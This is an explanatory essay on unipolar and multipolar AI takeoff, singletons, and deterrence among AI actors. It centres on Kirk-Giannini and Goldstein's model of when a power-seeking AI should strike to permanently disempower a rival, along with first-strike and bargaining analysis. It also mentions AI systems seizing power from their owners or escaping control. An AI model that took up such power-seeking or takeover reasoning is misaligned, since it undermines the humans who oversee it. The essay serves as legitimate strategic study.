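# Unipolar and multipolar AI takeoff, and deterrence among AI actors

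## What unipolar and multipolar takeoff mean

AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In a *unipolar outcome*, a single actor or unified coalition emerges from that period with enough power to decide the future even if all others oppose it. In a *multipolar outcome*, several actors survive the transition and none can dictate to the rest.

An *AI actor* is any state, company or autonomous AI system that can act strategically with advanced AI. Writers often mean only one of these. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy proposal, is about states. It contrasts a "Monopoly" strategy, in which one project tries to gain sole control of advanced AI, with a "Multipolar" strategy modelled on Cold War deterrence. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mean the AI systems themselves, and ask whether one superintelligence or several will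 shape the future. They also define "takeoff" more narrowly, as the period that begins when a strategic, power-seeking general AI comes into existence and ends once it is pursuing its goals on its own and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. Such a takeoff can end before the system is superintelligent.

In international relations, as the Munich Security Conference explains, a unipolar system has one great power, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. Most writers on AI distinguish only between one and several, so they would call a world with two AI superpowers multipolar.

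### Singletons and decisive advantages

The idea of a unipolar outcome owes much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

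The term "singleton" covers more than world dictatorships. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom (1998) had already said in a mailing-list message that a singleton could contain many independent minds. On his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but when a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

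One actor could come to dominate by gaining what Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other things large enough for complete world domination. To matter in the long run, the dominance also has to last. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the obvious way to achieve this, in which the leader stops every other AI programme by threat or by war. Force may not be necessary, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of an advantage that works through extremely effective persuasion.

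A decisive strategic advantage is always relative to the opposition. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. An actor that could destroy its rivals but would not survive the conflict does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

Historical examples are hard to pin down. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) opened an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, in which one participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local rebels were responsible for much of the Spanish success. The same participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world during its early atomic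 monopoly. Another doubted this, arguing that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity, and that a few more ruined cities would not have crippled it. People disagree about these cases even with hindsight, so an AI actor judging its own lead in advance would have good reason to be unsure.

### Bostrom and Hanson on the number of powers

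Bostrom thinks one power is the likelier result. In the singleton note he called it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and pointed to the long historical movement from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. (He allowed that some technologies, cryptography among them, might pull the other way.)

*Superintelligence* bases its case for a unipolar outcome on the speed of takeoff. Bostrom imagines an AI project that rises from the ability of one ordinary adult to a "crossover", after which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement, and then to parity with all of humanity combined. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries, and he considers a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one. He expects the *lag*, the time by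 which one actor's development trails another's, to be similar to the lags between the countries that built nuclear weapons or rockets, which ran to years and sometimes decades. A takeoff of a few weeks would therefore finish long before the runner-up's began. He concludes that a singleton would probably emerge unless the projects had joined forces beforehand.

The economist Robin Hanson set out and rejected that argument in 2014 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepts that machines will probably become better than people at nearly every mental task, but he finds it implausible that a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go in weeks from weaker than one person to stronger than everybody. "Intelligence", he says, is a name for being good at many tasks, and each task draws on many separate modules, so a much more intelligent system needs improved versions of thousands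 of them. He compares Bostrom's picture to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one and waving it about in the town square. To overtake the world, the project would have to improve its modules faster than everyone else put together. But the others are trying too, and if better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps them nearly as much. The project could hide its discoveries to keep rivals from building on them, but it would then lose revenue it needs to grow.

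The economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib in 2013 that he and Hanson both expected superintelligence, if it came, to arrive gradually and in a decentralised way, with no dramatic first-mover advantage. Many people disagree, and even *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which argues for decentralised futures, concedes that most plausible scenarios with short timelines lean unipolar, either because a government absorbs the leading laboratories or because one AI escapes control.

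People also disagree about whether anyone would notice a single system pulling ahead. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that an AI's owners could miss its early growth even before it was superintelligent, because developers do not know what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards. A gap could therefore open without anyone intending it. The paper is answering the objection that a dominant AI's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners missed a stage when it was not yet superintelligent.

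Events since 2014 support Hanson's view only in part. *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) lists GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, which three rival companies released in February and March 2026. That looks more like Hanson's crowded field than like a bomb project with a head start of years. But these are large general-purpose models, which their developers train on vast datasets and then adapt to many tasks. That fits badly with a world in which progress means improving thousands of separate modules. A close race before the crossover is also weak evidence about what happens afterward, and Bostrom's argument rests mainly on that later period.

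### What counts as one actor

Scholars disagree about the number of poles even among ordinary great powers. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the United States is so much more powerful than any other state that the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, argues that their own indicators of power suggest the opposite. With AI, it is also unclear what unit to count.

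If two states each have one AI project and neither can dictate to the other, the world is multipolar, with two poles. That count assumes that each government controls its project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that advanced systems may have goals of their own and seize power. In that case there are up to four actors, the two states and their AIs, and if one state "wins" the race, its AI may be the only pole left. The number of poles also depends on whether we count companies or states. The three developers of the models just mentioned compete with one another, but all are American, so counting by state treats them as one actor.

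A thousand copies of one model could count as one agent or as a thousand, each with its own task and memory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. Claude, running as an agent in a phone app, makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow home internet connection. Working with several other AI systems, the copies end up routing traffic through a defence contractor's network, and the FBI comes to the door. For legal purposes, the paper proposes identifying stable entities with distinct and coherent sets of goals, because those are what a sanction can usefully target.

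A *sanction* is any penalty that others impose on an attacker in response, from ending trade to armed retaliation. By Arbel and colleagues' reasoning, it deters an AI only if it hinders the AI's goal on balance and falls on the right AI. If all thousand copies work for the same end and one of them attacks somebody, deleting that copy achieves very little because the other 999 carry on, so the copies count as one actor for the purposes of deterrence.

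*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses a different method to reach a similar count. It groups an AI agent and everything the agent replicates into one "collection" under one responsible legal person, regardless of the members' goals. The two methods can give different counts. If two rival companies each run 500 copies of the same model, the legal method gives two collections. The goal-based method gives two actors if the copies have adopted their employers' aims, and one if they all still share the same underlying goals despite their instructions.

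According to a comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, it is quite plausible that rival AI factions will never exist, because all the AIs may be copies of one base model or products of similar training. This seems too quick as a general rule. Humans are built to nearly the same design and still quarrel over values, and small differences in training or later experience might also separate AI systems. A shared origin is evidence of shared goals, but whether the goals are actually shared has to be checked.

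The last case is many AI systems with different goals under one enforceable agreement. Bostrom discusses almost the same case, using the example of a moral code, which could include a rule that followers favour each other. Once enough agents have joined, and if monitoring and enforcement work, the remaining agents do better by joining too. If the code became universal, and prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, it would be a singleton, even if its members varied widely.

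It makes sense to count a group of actors as one when they share an authority that can stop any member from attacking another, just as diplomats treat the United States as one party. A treaty that bans one weapon leaves its signatories free to fight over everything else, and a treaty that any member can safely break leaves them as separate as before. Two rivals who hold back out of fear of each other also remain two actors, because they have neither common goals nor a common authority. If an agreement covers only part of the world, the outcome is unipolar only when its members together can overrule everyone outside it.

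### During the takeoff and after it

A *multipolar takeoff* has several actors during the transition, but it need not lead to a multipolar end state. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, two AI systems go through takeoff, yet the outcome is still unipolar whenever the leader can strike before the other has a defence ready. The world may also stay multipolar through one transition and become unipolar in the next. Bostrom thinks that if emulations of human brains arrive before superintelligent software, a later explosion in software will produce a singleton even if the emulations leave the world with several powers. The powers may also merge peacefully, under an agreement of the kind just described.

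A unipolar takeoff could also lead to a multipolar world, at least in principle, if an actor with a decisive lead chose to share power. *Superintelligence 17*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on multipolar scenarios, notes that a multipolar world might arise naturally or that people might create one deliberately for safety.

Separating the transition from the long-run outcome resolves some of the disagreement between Bostrom and Hanson. Hanson argues that no small project will overtake the rest of the world within weeks during the transition. Bostrom's early note hypothesizes that a singleton will eventually form, which would be true even if one formed by treaty two centuries after a multipolar takeoff, so both could be right. Their main disagreement is over the claim in *Superintelligence* that the first project to complete the transition will probably gain control of the world.

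Bostrom suggests that a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever. A multipolar world would remain vulnerable, because one successful attack could end it at any time.

### Deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an attack by influencing the attacker's decision. *Deterrence by denial* makes an attack unlikely to succeed, so there is little point in trying. A steel bollard does this by making it nearly impossible to park on a pavement. *Deterrence by punishment* leaves the attack possible but threatens a penalty afterwards, as a parking fine does. Among AI actors, a *third party* is one that is neither the attacker nor the target and could impose a sanction, like a warden who tickets a car blocking a pedestrian's way.

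The number of AI actors might affect how attractive it is to attack any one of them, because third parties can respond. If there are only two actors, a completely successful attack removes the only one that could have punished it. If there are ten, the attacker has to consider what the other eight will do. They might retaliate together or do nothing, or some might join the attack for a share of the spoils.

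## Whether the leader can strike before a rival is defended

Fear of punishment will not stop an attacker that can disable everyone who might punish it. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, examines whether the leading AI could do that. In their Lag-Attack-Defense model of two power-seeking AI systems, the leader prepares an attack, the follower prepares a defence, and the outcome depends on which finishes first.

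### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers another actor unless that actor already has a defence. This is a high bar. Stealing a rival's files or shutting down its servers for a week would not count. The model has four quantities, all of them lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is the length of an AI's takeoff, in the authors' narrow sense that ends once it can attack or defend on its own.
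- Lag time (LT) is the gap between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long an AI needs, once its takeoff is over, to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it needs to plan and carry out a defence.

In the model, computing power, intelligence and other resources matter only because they affect how long an AI needs to attack and to defend. An AI with no internet access, for example, would need longer for both.

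Suppose a clock starts when the leader's takeoff begins. The leader finishes its takeoff at TT and can strike at TT + AT. The follower begins its takeoff at LT, finishes at LT + TT, and has its defence ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if its strike comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

If this holds, the outcome is unipolar. If attack time is longer than lag and defence time together, the outcome is multipolar.

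Takeoff time drops out because the follower in the model has no defence at all until its own takeoff is over, even when it is 95% of the way through. If the follower starts six months late, the leader finishes six months earlier, whether takeoff lasts a week or ten years. Yet in a one-week takeoff the leader finishes long before the follower begins, while in a ten-year takeoff the follower is close behind the whole way. Bostrom's case for a single dominant power rests on a fast takeoff for this reason. It is hard to believe that the follower would have no defence until the end of a ten-year takeoff, since it and everyone else would have years to build ordinary defences.

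The cancellation also requires both systems to take equally long to get through takeoff. If the follower could copy the leader's methods and finish three months faster, it would make up three months of its lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that an AI with human-friendly values might be slightly less capable than one without them. Such an AI could take longer at every stage.

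Another way to write the condition is AT − DT < LT. The follower survives only if attacking takes longer than defending by more than the lag. With a lag of four months, an attack that takes three months always succeeds, because it lands before the follower has finished its takeoff. If the attack takes six months, the follower has to complete its defence in under two months to survive.

Slowing both sides down can therefore save the follower. In an example from the draft, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence takes 50, and the follower lags by 51. The leader can strike at 100, just before the follower's defence is ready at 101. If scarce resources make attack and defence each take half as long again, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 126, so the follower is protected in time. Speeding both sides up helps the leader if the lag stays the same, even when attack and defence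 speed up in equal proportion. If better AI halves both times, the leader can strike at 50, well before the follower's defence is ready at 76.

The simple version of the model makes eight assumptions:

- The leader can only attack or pursue its other goals, and the follower can only defend or pursue its own.
- Each acts as soon as it can.
- Both know which of them is ahead.
- There are only two AI systems.
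- An attack always succeeds against a target without a completed defence and always fails against a target with one.
- There is only one round.
- Neither knows what the other has chosen to do.
- The two cannot avoid the conflict by bargaining.

Later versions in the draft drop the first four assumptions, for instance by letting the leader weigh the gains from winning against the losses from failing. The draft defends the assumption about bargaining by arguing that the follower has no reason to offer concessions, since the leader could accept them and then attack anyway.

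### Turning the condition into a probability

Nobody knows the three times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer two ways to work with guesses. One is to guess only their order, from longest to shortest. The leader wins if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time, which settles four of the six possible orders. The probabilities below are their example of someone who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days, and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack.

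| Ordering, longest time first | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Unipolar |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Unipolar |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Unipolar |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Depends on the exact times |

The four unipolar rows add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because an attack can take longer than either the lag or the defence but less than the two combined. If the attack takes ten days, the lag is six days and the defence takes five, the leader wins by a day. The person in the example should therefore put the chance of a unipolar outcome between 0.92 and 1.

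The other method needs a full probability distribution for each time. Suppose all three are normally distributed, with means of 15 for the lag (LT), 30 for the attack (AT) and 3 for the defence (DT), and standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1. The leader wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This quantity has a mean of 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 and, if the three times are independent, a variance of 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.36. Zero is then about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of a unipolar outcome is about 0.003. If the means are instead 60, 6 and 3, and the standard deviations 3, 1 and 1, the chance is almost exactly 1.

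I would not read much into such extreme answers. A standard deviation of 3 on an attack time of 30 assumes we know the length of an unprecedented operation to within about 10%. If the standard deviations for lag and attack are 10 instead of 3, the same means give a chance of about 0.20, though this calculation is crude because it allows some negative lags. The method is useful for seeing what a set of beliefs implies, but it cannot make up for missing inputs.

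### Bostrom's argument from the shape of takeoff

Bostrom argues that the lag between two projects can matter more at some points in a takeoff than at others. In his example, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein report it, an AI takes a year to get from the human level to strong superintelligence. It improves slowly for nine months until it reaches the crossover, after which it mostly improves itself and needs only three more months. The leading project has a six-month head start, so it finishes in month 12, when its rival is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage.

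In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, the shape of the takeoff makes no difference. The follower stays six months behind the leader throughout, and it is safe if it completes its defence in time. Bostrom's view differs because he thinks a large enough gap in ability decides a conflict, whereas in the model a completed defence works against an attacker of any strength.

Economists who study conflict have a tool for cases in between, the *contest success function*. It takes what each side puts into a fight and returns each side's chance of winning. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest two forms for AI, with C₁ and C₂ standing for the computing power that the leader and the follower spend on the conflict:

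- In the ratio form, the leader's chance is C₁ᵐ / (C₁ᵐ + C₂ᵐ).
- In the difference form, it is 1 / (1 + e^(k(C₂ − C₁))).

The numbers m and k set how much an advantage counts. In the ratio form, a leader with twice the follower's resources wins two times in three when m = 1 and eight times in nine when m = 3. The difference form depends only on the absolute gap, so a leader with 102 units of resources against 101 has the same chance of winning as one with 2 against 1. The ratio form would treat the contest of 102 against 101 as almost even.

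If the same formulas use capability instead of computing power, the shape of the takeoff matters again. Suppose an AI's capability doubles once during Bostrom's nine slow months and then once a month for the three fast ones. In month 6, when the follower starts, the leader is ahead by about 1.6 to 1, and with m = 1 its chance of winning is 61%. In month 12 it is ahead by about 10 to 1 and its chance is 91%. If the leader then stops improving, the follower draws level in month 18 and the leader's chance falls to 50%. The lag is six months throughout, but the leader's chance of winning is much higher around month 12 than before or after.

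Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if success or failure is no longer certain, they must also give up the claim that shape is irrelevant, and they leave open which approach is better. They say that their picture of AI conflict draws heavily on cybersecurity, which is why a completed defence stops every later attack in the model. A few defences might work that way, such as cutting a machine off from every network. For most defences, Bostrom's view seems more plausible to me, because a much more capable attacker can look for routes that the defender never thought to close, including persuading the people who run the defences.

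Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects a multipolar outcome partly because he thinks returns to intelligence are sublinear, meaning each addition to an AI's intelligence helps it less than the one before. In the ratio form, that would be like a small m, and even a tenfold lead in capability might leave the follower a fair chance.

### How long the lag is

Bostrom expected lags of years, like those between the countries that built nuclear weapons. The gaps between today's AI developers are much shorter. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, by an average of four months since January.

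Four months is probably too low an estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI used a generous standard, counting an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it did better in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. Requiring a higher score outright makes the lag six months. The average gap was also 8 points on the index. Epoch later found that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests. According to *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private testers often run open models through outside providers, and poor service from those providers may exaggerate the difference.

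Some comparisons make the field look closer than it is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a lag of only 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but that is the age of the closed model whose score it matched. The best closed model at the time scored 60 on the same index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Similarly, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Epoch AI measured the gap in time and found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

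For a first strike, skill in cyber operations matters more than general ability. In July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks, and from almost seven months earlier on a long simulated attack on a company network. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, puts the successor GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened since July.

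A lag of half a year is a lot when progress is this fast. Lyptus Research, whose results The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes, measured how long the hacking tasks that AI can complete would take a human. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models trail by about 5.7 months, so they can manage tasks roughly half as long. In the ratio form with m = 1, a two-to-one advantage of this kind would give the leader two chances in three. (Task length is only a stand-in for capability, and nobody knows the right value of m.)

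The leader's nearest rival is usually another closed developer, and the gaps between closed developers are shorter still. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer than any one model's, though, because a model can lose first place to its own developer's next release, as OpenAI's o1-mini did to o1.

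Millidge also gives narrow gaps between competitors as a reason to expect a multipolar outcome, but a short lag protects the follower only when attacks are slow and defences are quick. For example, a seven-week lead is enough if an attack takes six weeks.

All of these figures are weak evidence about a takeoff. They compare released models, and Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best ones, for safety or commercial reasons. A laboratory's internal lead could therefore be months longer than its public one. Followers also learn from what leaders release, for instance by training on a rival model's answers, so a leader planning an attack could slow them down by releasing nothing. But a follower that stole the leader's model would immediately cut the lag to almost nothing.

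The lag could also change suddenly without anyone hiding or stealing anything. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that when capability grows in unpredictable jumps, the second AI to make a jump may do so long after the first. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. The open models in AISI's July comparison had matched only closed models from February or earlier, and AISI does not use that result to predict how soon open models will repeat the April jumps.

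### Whether attack or defence is faster

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that defence probably takes longer than attack in cyber conflict, at least when neither side has invested much. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker finds one at random while the defender finds and fixes one at random. The attack fails only if both found the same flaw, so it succeeds 99 times in 100.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that the balance can shift towards defence as investment grows, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein adopt the idea. If a system has 100 flaws and both sides find all of them, the defender has fixed everything and the attack always fails. But the shift comes very late. If each side finds 99, the attack still succeeds 99 times in 100, because it fails only when both sides missed the same flaw. The balance would shift earlier if the defender searched harder than the attacker,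 or if both tended to find the same easy flaws first.

AI makes it easier for both sides to search for software flaws, so defenders could eventually find nearly all of them. In a takeoff, they would need to do so before the leader strikes. Recent findings are not very encouraging. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that an attacker has to find a weakness and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. Mythos Preview was a major advance across about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test exploit-building. A defender can fix many flaws without building an exploit, so progress in exploit-building seems to help attackers more than progress in searching would.

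Defence time also has to include the wait between writing a fix and installing it on every machine. During that wait, publishing the fix helps the attacker. In a report from late October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which is well behind the frontier, could write working exploits from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

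Some evidence suggests that a weaker AI can help with defence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The breach had already happened, so the episode shows that a follower's model can help with the response, but not whether it could have kept the attackers out.

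All this evidence concerns break-ins, and the attack in the model is much larger. AISI's simulated company network has about 20 machines and no active defenders, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through it. To disempower a rival AI permanently, an attacker would have to deal with every copy and backup and stop the rival's owners from rebuilding it. That could require control of physical places, or new weapons. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an argument by its researchers JS Denain and Anson Ho that predictions of advanced technology from AI often rest only on how capable the AI will be, without serious analysis of how hard the technology is to build. An attack that depended on such technology could take years, even for an AI that can break into a network within hours.

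Nobody has measured attack time in this larger sense, and I think it is the most important unknown in the model. If permanently disabling a rival takes weeks, a lead of a few months is easily enough. If it takes years, a rival six months behind will usually have time to defend itself, unless the leader has become so much more capable that no defence works.

The follower's developers can start on defence before takeoff begins. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend that human engineers find and fix weaknesses in advance, perhaps with AI tools that patch software automatically. In the model, this shortens defence time. It could even protect a follower whose lag is longer than the attack, if the work is finished before the follower's takeoff begins and the defence holds without the follower's own AI to run it.

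## When an attack is worth its risk

A leader that could probably disable its rival may still decide not to try, because a failed attack can leave it worse off. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this choice by assuming that each AI system takes the action with the highest expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the worth of each possible result by its probability and adding the products.

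### The attack threshold

Let V be the value to the leader of attacking and winning, F the value of attacking and failing, and N the value of not attacking. If its chance of victory is p, it attacks when

pV + (1 − p)F > N

Subtracting F from both sides and dividing by V − F gives

p > (N − F) / (V − F)

The right-hand side is the *attack threshold*, the lowest chance of victory at which an attack pays.

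Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect V to be far higher than N, because a winner can pursue its goals without interference. They expect N to be higher than F, because a system that attacks and fails has wasted resources, and its target may retaliate or stop trading with it. They give no numbers for these values, so the ones below are only illustrations.

| Case | V | N | F | Attack threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
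| Failure costs little | 100 | 40 | 30 | 14% |
| Failure costs a lot | 100 | 40 | −60 | 62.5% |
| Failure costs nothing | 100 | 40 | 40 | 0% |
| Victory is worth less | 50 | 40 | 30 | 50% |

When failing is no worse than holding back, the leader should attack if it has any chance of success. The last row corresponds to another of their suggestions, to design AI systems that gain less from domination, for example by making them care much less about the distant future than about the near future.

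Even a severe penalty might not deter a confident leader. An attacker with the beliefs in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's earlier example, which puts the chance of victory at 92% or more, would attack in all four cases. With V = 100 and N = 40, the value of failure would have to be below −650 to deter it. It may be easier to make such a leader less confident, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest limiting what AI systems can find out about each other's capabilities.

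The follower's choice is simpler. Being destroyed is about equally bad for the follower whether or not it tried to defend itself, so it should build a defence even if the defence will probably come too late. The paper concludes that leaders will almost always attack and followers will almost always defend, unless failure carries a substantial penalty.

### When either side may attack

If the follower can attack too, it has two disadvantages. Its attack is delayed by its lag behind the leader, so if the leader is building a defence, the attack succeeds only if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the defence time. The follower also has no defence while it prepares its attack, so a leader that also attacks will destroy it first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect a follower to attack only if it is nearly sure that the leader will not.

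They also think the leader has little reason to defend, because a failed attack and a successful defence both leave it alive with a hostile rival, and attacking at least gives it some chance of winning. But this is true only when a failed attack does the leader little harm. At F = −60, a leader with a poor chance of victory would do much better to defend.

An AI system may not know whether it is ahead of its rival. Suppose it is sure that they are six months apart but thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind. It then has a lower chance of winning, and a higher risk of suffering the first strike, than if it were sure it was ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both differences give it more reason to choose defence, and they recommend increasing this kind of uncertainty.

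Their conclusion depends on whether a system that is behind can defend itself. Suppose a system has even odds of leading and faces a rival that will attack as soon as it can. Let victory be worth 100, destruction −100 and a successful defence 35. If the system attacks, it wins when it leads and is destroyed when it trails, so attacking is worth 0 on average. If it defends, it survives when it leads, and survives with probability q when it trails. Defending is then worth 67.5q − 32.5 on average, which is above zero only if q is more than about 48%. If q is lower, the system does better to attack, even though it doesn't know whether it leads.

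With more than two systems, an attacker has to defeat every rival to dominate. It must split its resources among them and strike each one before that rival's defence is ready. If it has an 80% chance of defeating each rival and the results are independent, its chance of defeating all of them is 64% with two rivals, 33% with five and 11% with ten.

Success against one rival might not be independent of success against the others. If ten rivals run similar software, one flaw could let an attacker defeat them all, and the chance of doing so could stay near 80%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein would therefore like AI systems to have different weaknesses, though they warn that this variety could make it harder to use one alignment method for all of them. They also count an attack as a failure if any rival survives, but grant that disabling one important rival might bring large rewards.

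### The incentive to strike first

More rivals also mean more possible attackers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count this as another reason to defend. But the danger of being attacked also lowers N, the value of not attacking, and they acknowledge that a leader has to fear a rival that may one day overtake it. If N falls far enough, an attack can be worth the risk even when it will probably fail.

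In the example with ten rivals, where V = 100, N = 40 and F = 30, the chance of defeating them all is 11%. This is below the threshold of 14%, so the system should hold back. Now suppose that each rival has a 5% chance of destroying any system without a defence, and that destruction is worth −100. Together the ten rivals then have a 40% chance of destroying it. N drops to about −16, and F drops to about −22 because a system that has attacked and failed faces the same danger. The threshold falls to 5%, which is below the 11% chance of success, so the attack is worth its risk.

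The system could defend instead. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, one completed defence protects it against any number of rivals. Even a partial defence can be better than attacking. In this example, attacking is worth about −9, while a defence that only cut the danger from 40% to 30% would be worth about −5.5. A heavy penalty for failure also removes the incentive to attack. If F starts at −60, the same fear lowers the threshold only to 34%.

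Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are therefore right that having more rivals favours defence, as long as each system can get a partly effective defence in time. If a system cannot, and a failed attack would do it little harm, having more rivals can encourage it to strike first. The 5% would not stay fixed, because each system that becomes more willing to attack out of fear gives the others more reason to fear it.

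### Why rivals fight instead of bargaining

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a peaceful division that both would prefer to war. The political scientist James Fearon built a theory of war on this point in 1995, and Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

Suppose A and B dispute resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and the war would destroy a share d of the resources. A can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both do better than war under any deal that gives A a share between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). If A has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, A's share in such a deal is between 40% and 60%.

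The range of deals that both sides would prefer to fighting is as wide as the share of the stakes that war would destroy. This is a worry with AI, because a cyberattack that disabled a rival and left its data centres intact would destroy very little. Such deals would still exist, but the range would be narrower, so a smaller misjudgement could prevent agreement.

Fearon gives two conditions under which rational actors may fight anyway. One is private information that the actors have reasons to misrepresent. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of the resources and the winner would take the rest. If A thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and B thinks its own chance is 70%, then A expects 64% of the original resources from war and B expects 56%. These add up to 120%, so no division can give both sides what they expect. They could correct the mistake by revealing their strength, but each gains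 by bluffing.

The other condition is that the actors cannot commit to a deal. Suppose one side has an even chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance next year. Next year it will demand at least 72% of the resources, leaving its rival with 28% at most. The rival can expect 40% if it fights now. A promise not to raise the demand would solve the problem if kept, but the side gaining strength will have a strong incentive to break it.

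Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both conditions hold between power-seeking AI systems. In their view, anything the leader extracts from the follower makes the leader stronger for a later attack. They accept that a leader might keep a bargain if it had a lot to gain from trade, and that designers could give AI systems a drive to tell the truth and keep promises.

The main objection to applying Fearon's conditions to AI is that an AI system, unlike a state, might be able to open its code to a rival's inspection, or modify itself so that it could not break an agreement. This would help with both problems, but only if the rival could tell from the code what the system would do and could be sure that no unmodified copy existed elsewhere. At present, even developers have limited insight into how their systems reach decisions.

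The theory also conflicts with the earlier advice to keep AI systems ignorant of each other's capabilities. Secrecy may make an attacker less confident, but it also makes a deal harder to reach, because rivals are less able to agree on who would win. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this and say their advice assumes that AI systems cannot bargain. If agreements can hold, secrecy could make war more likely.

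### War between AI and humanity

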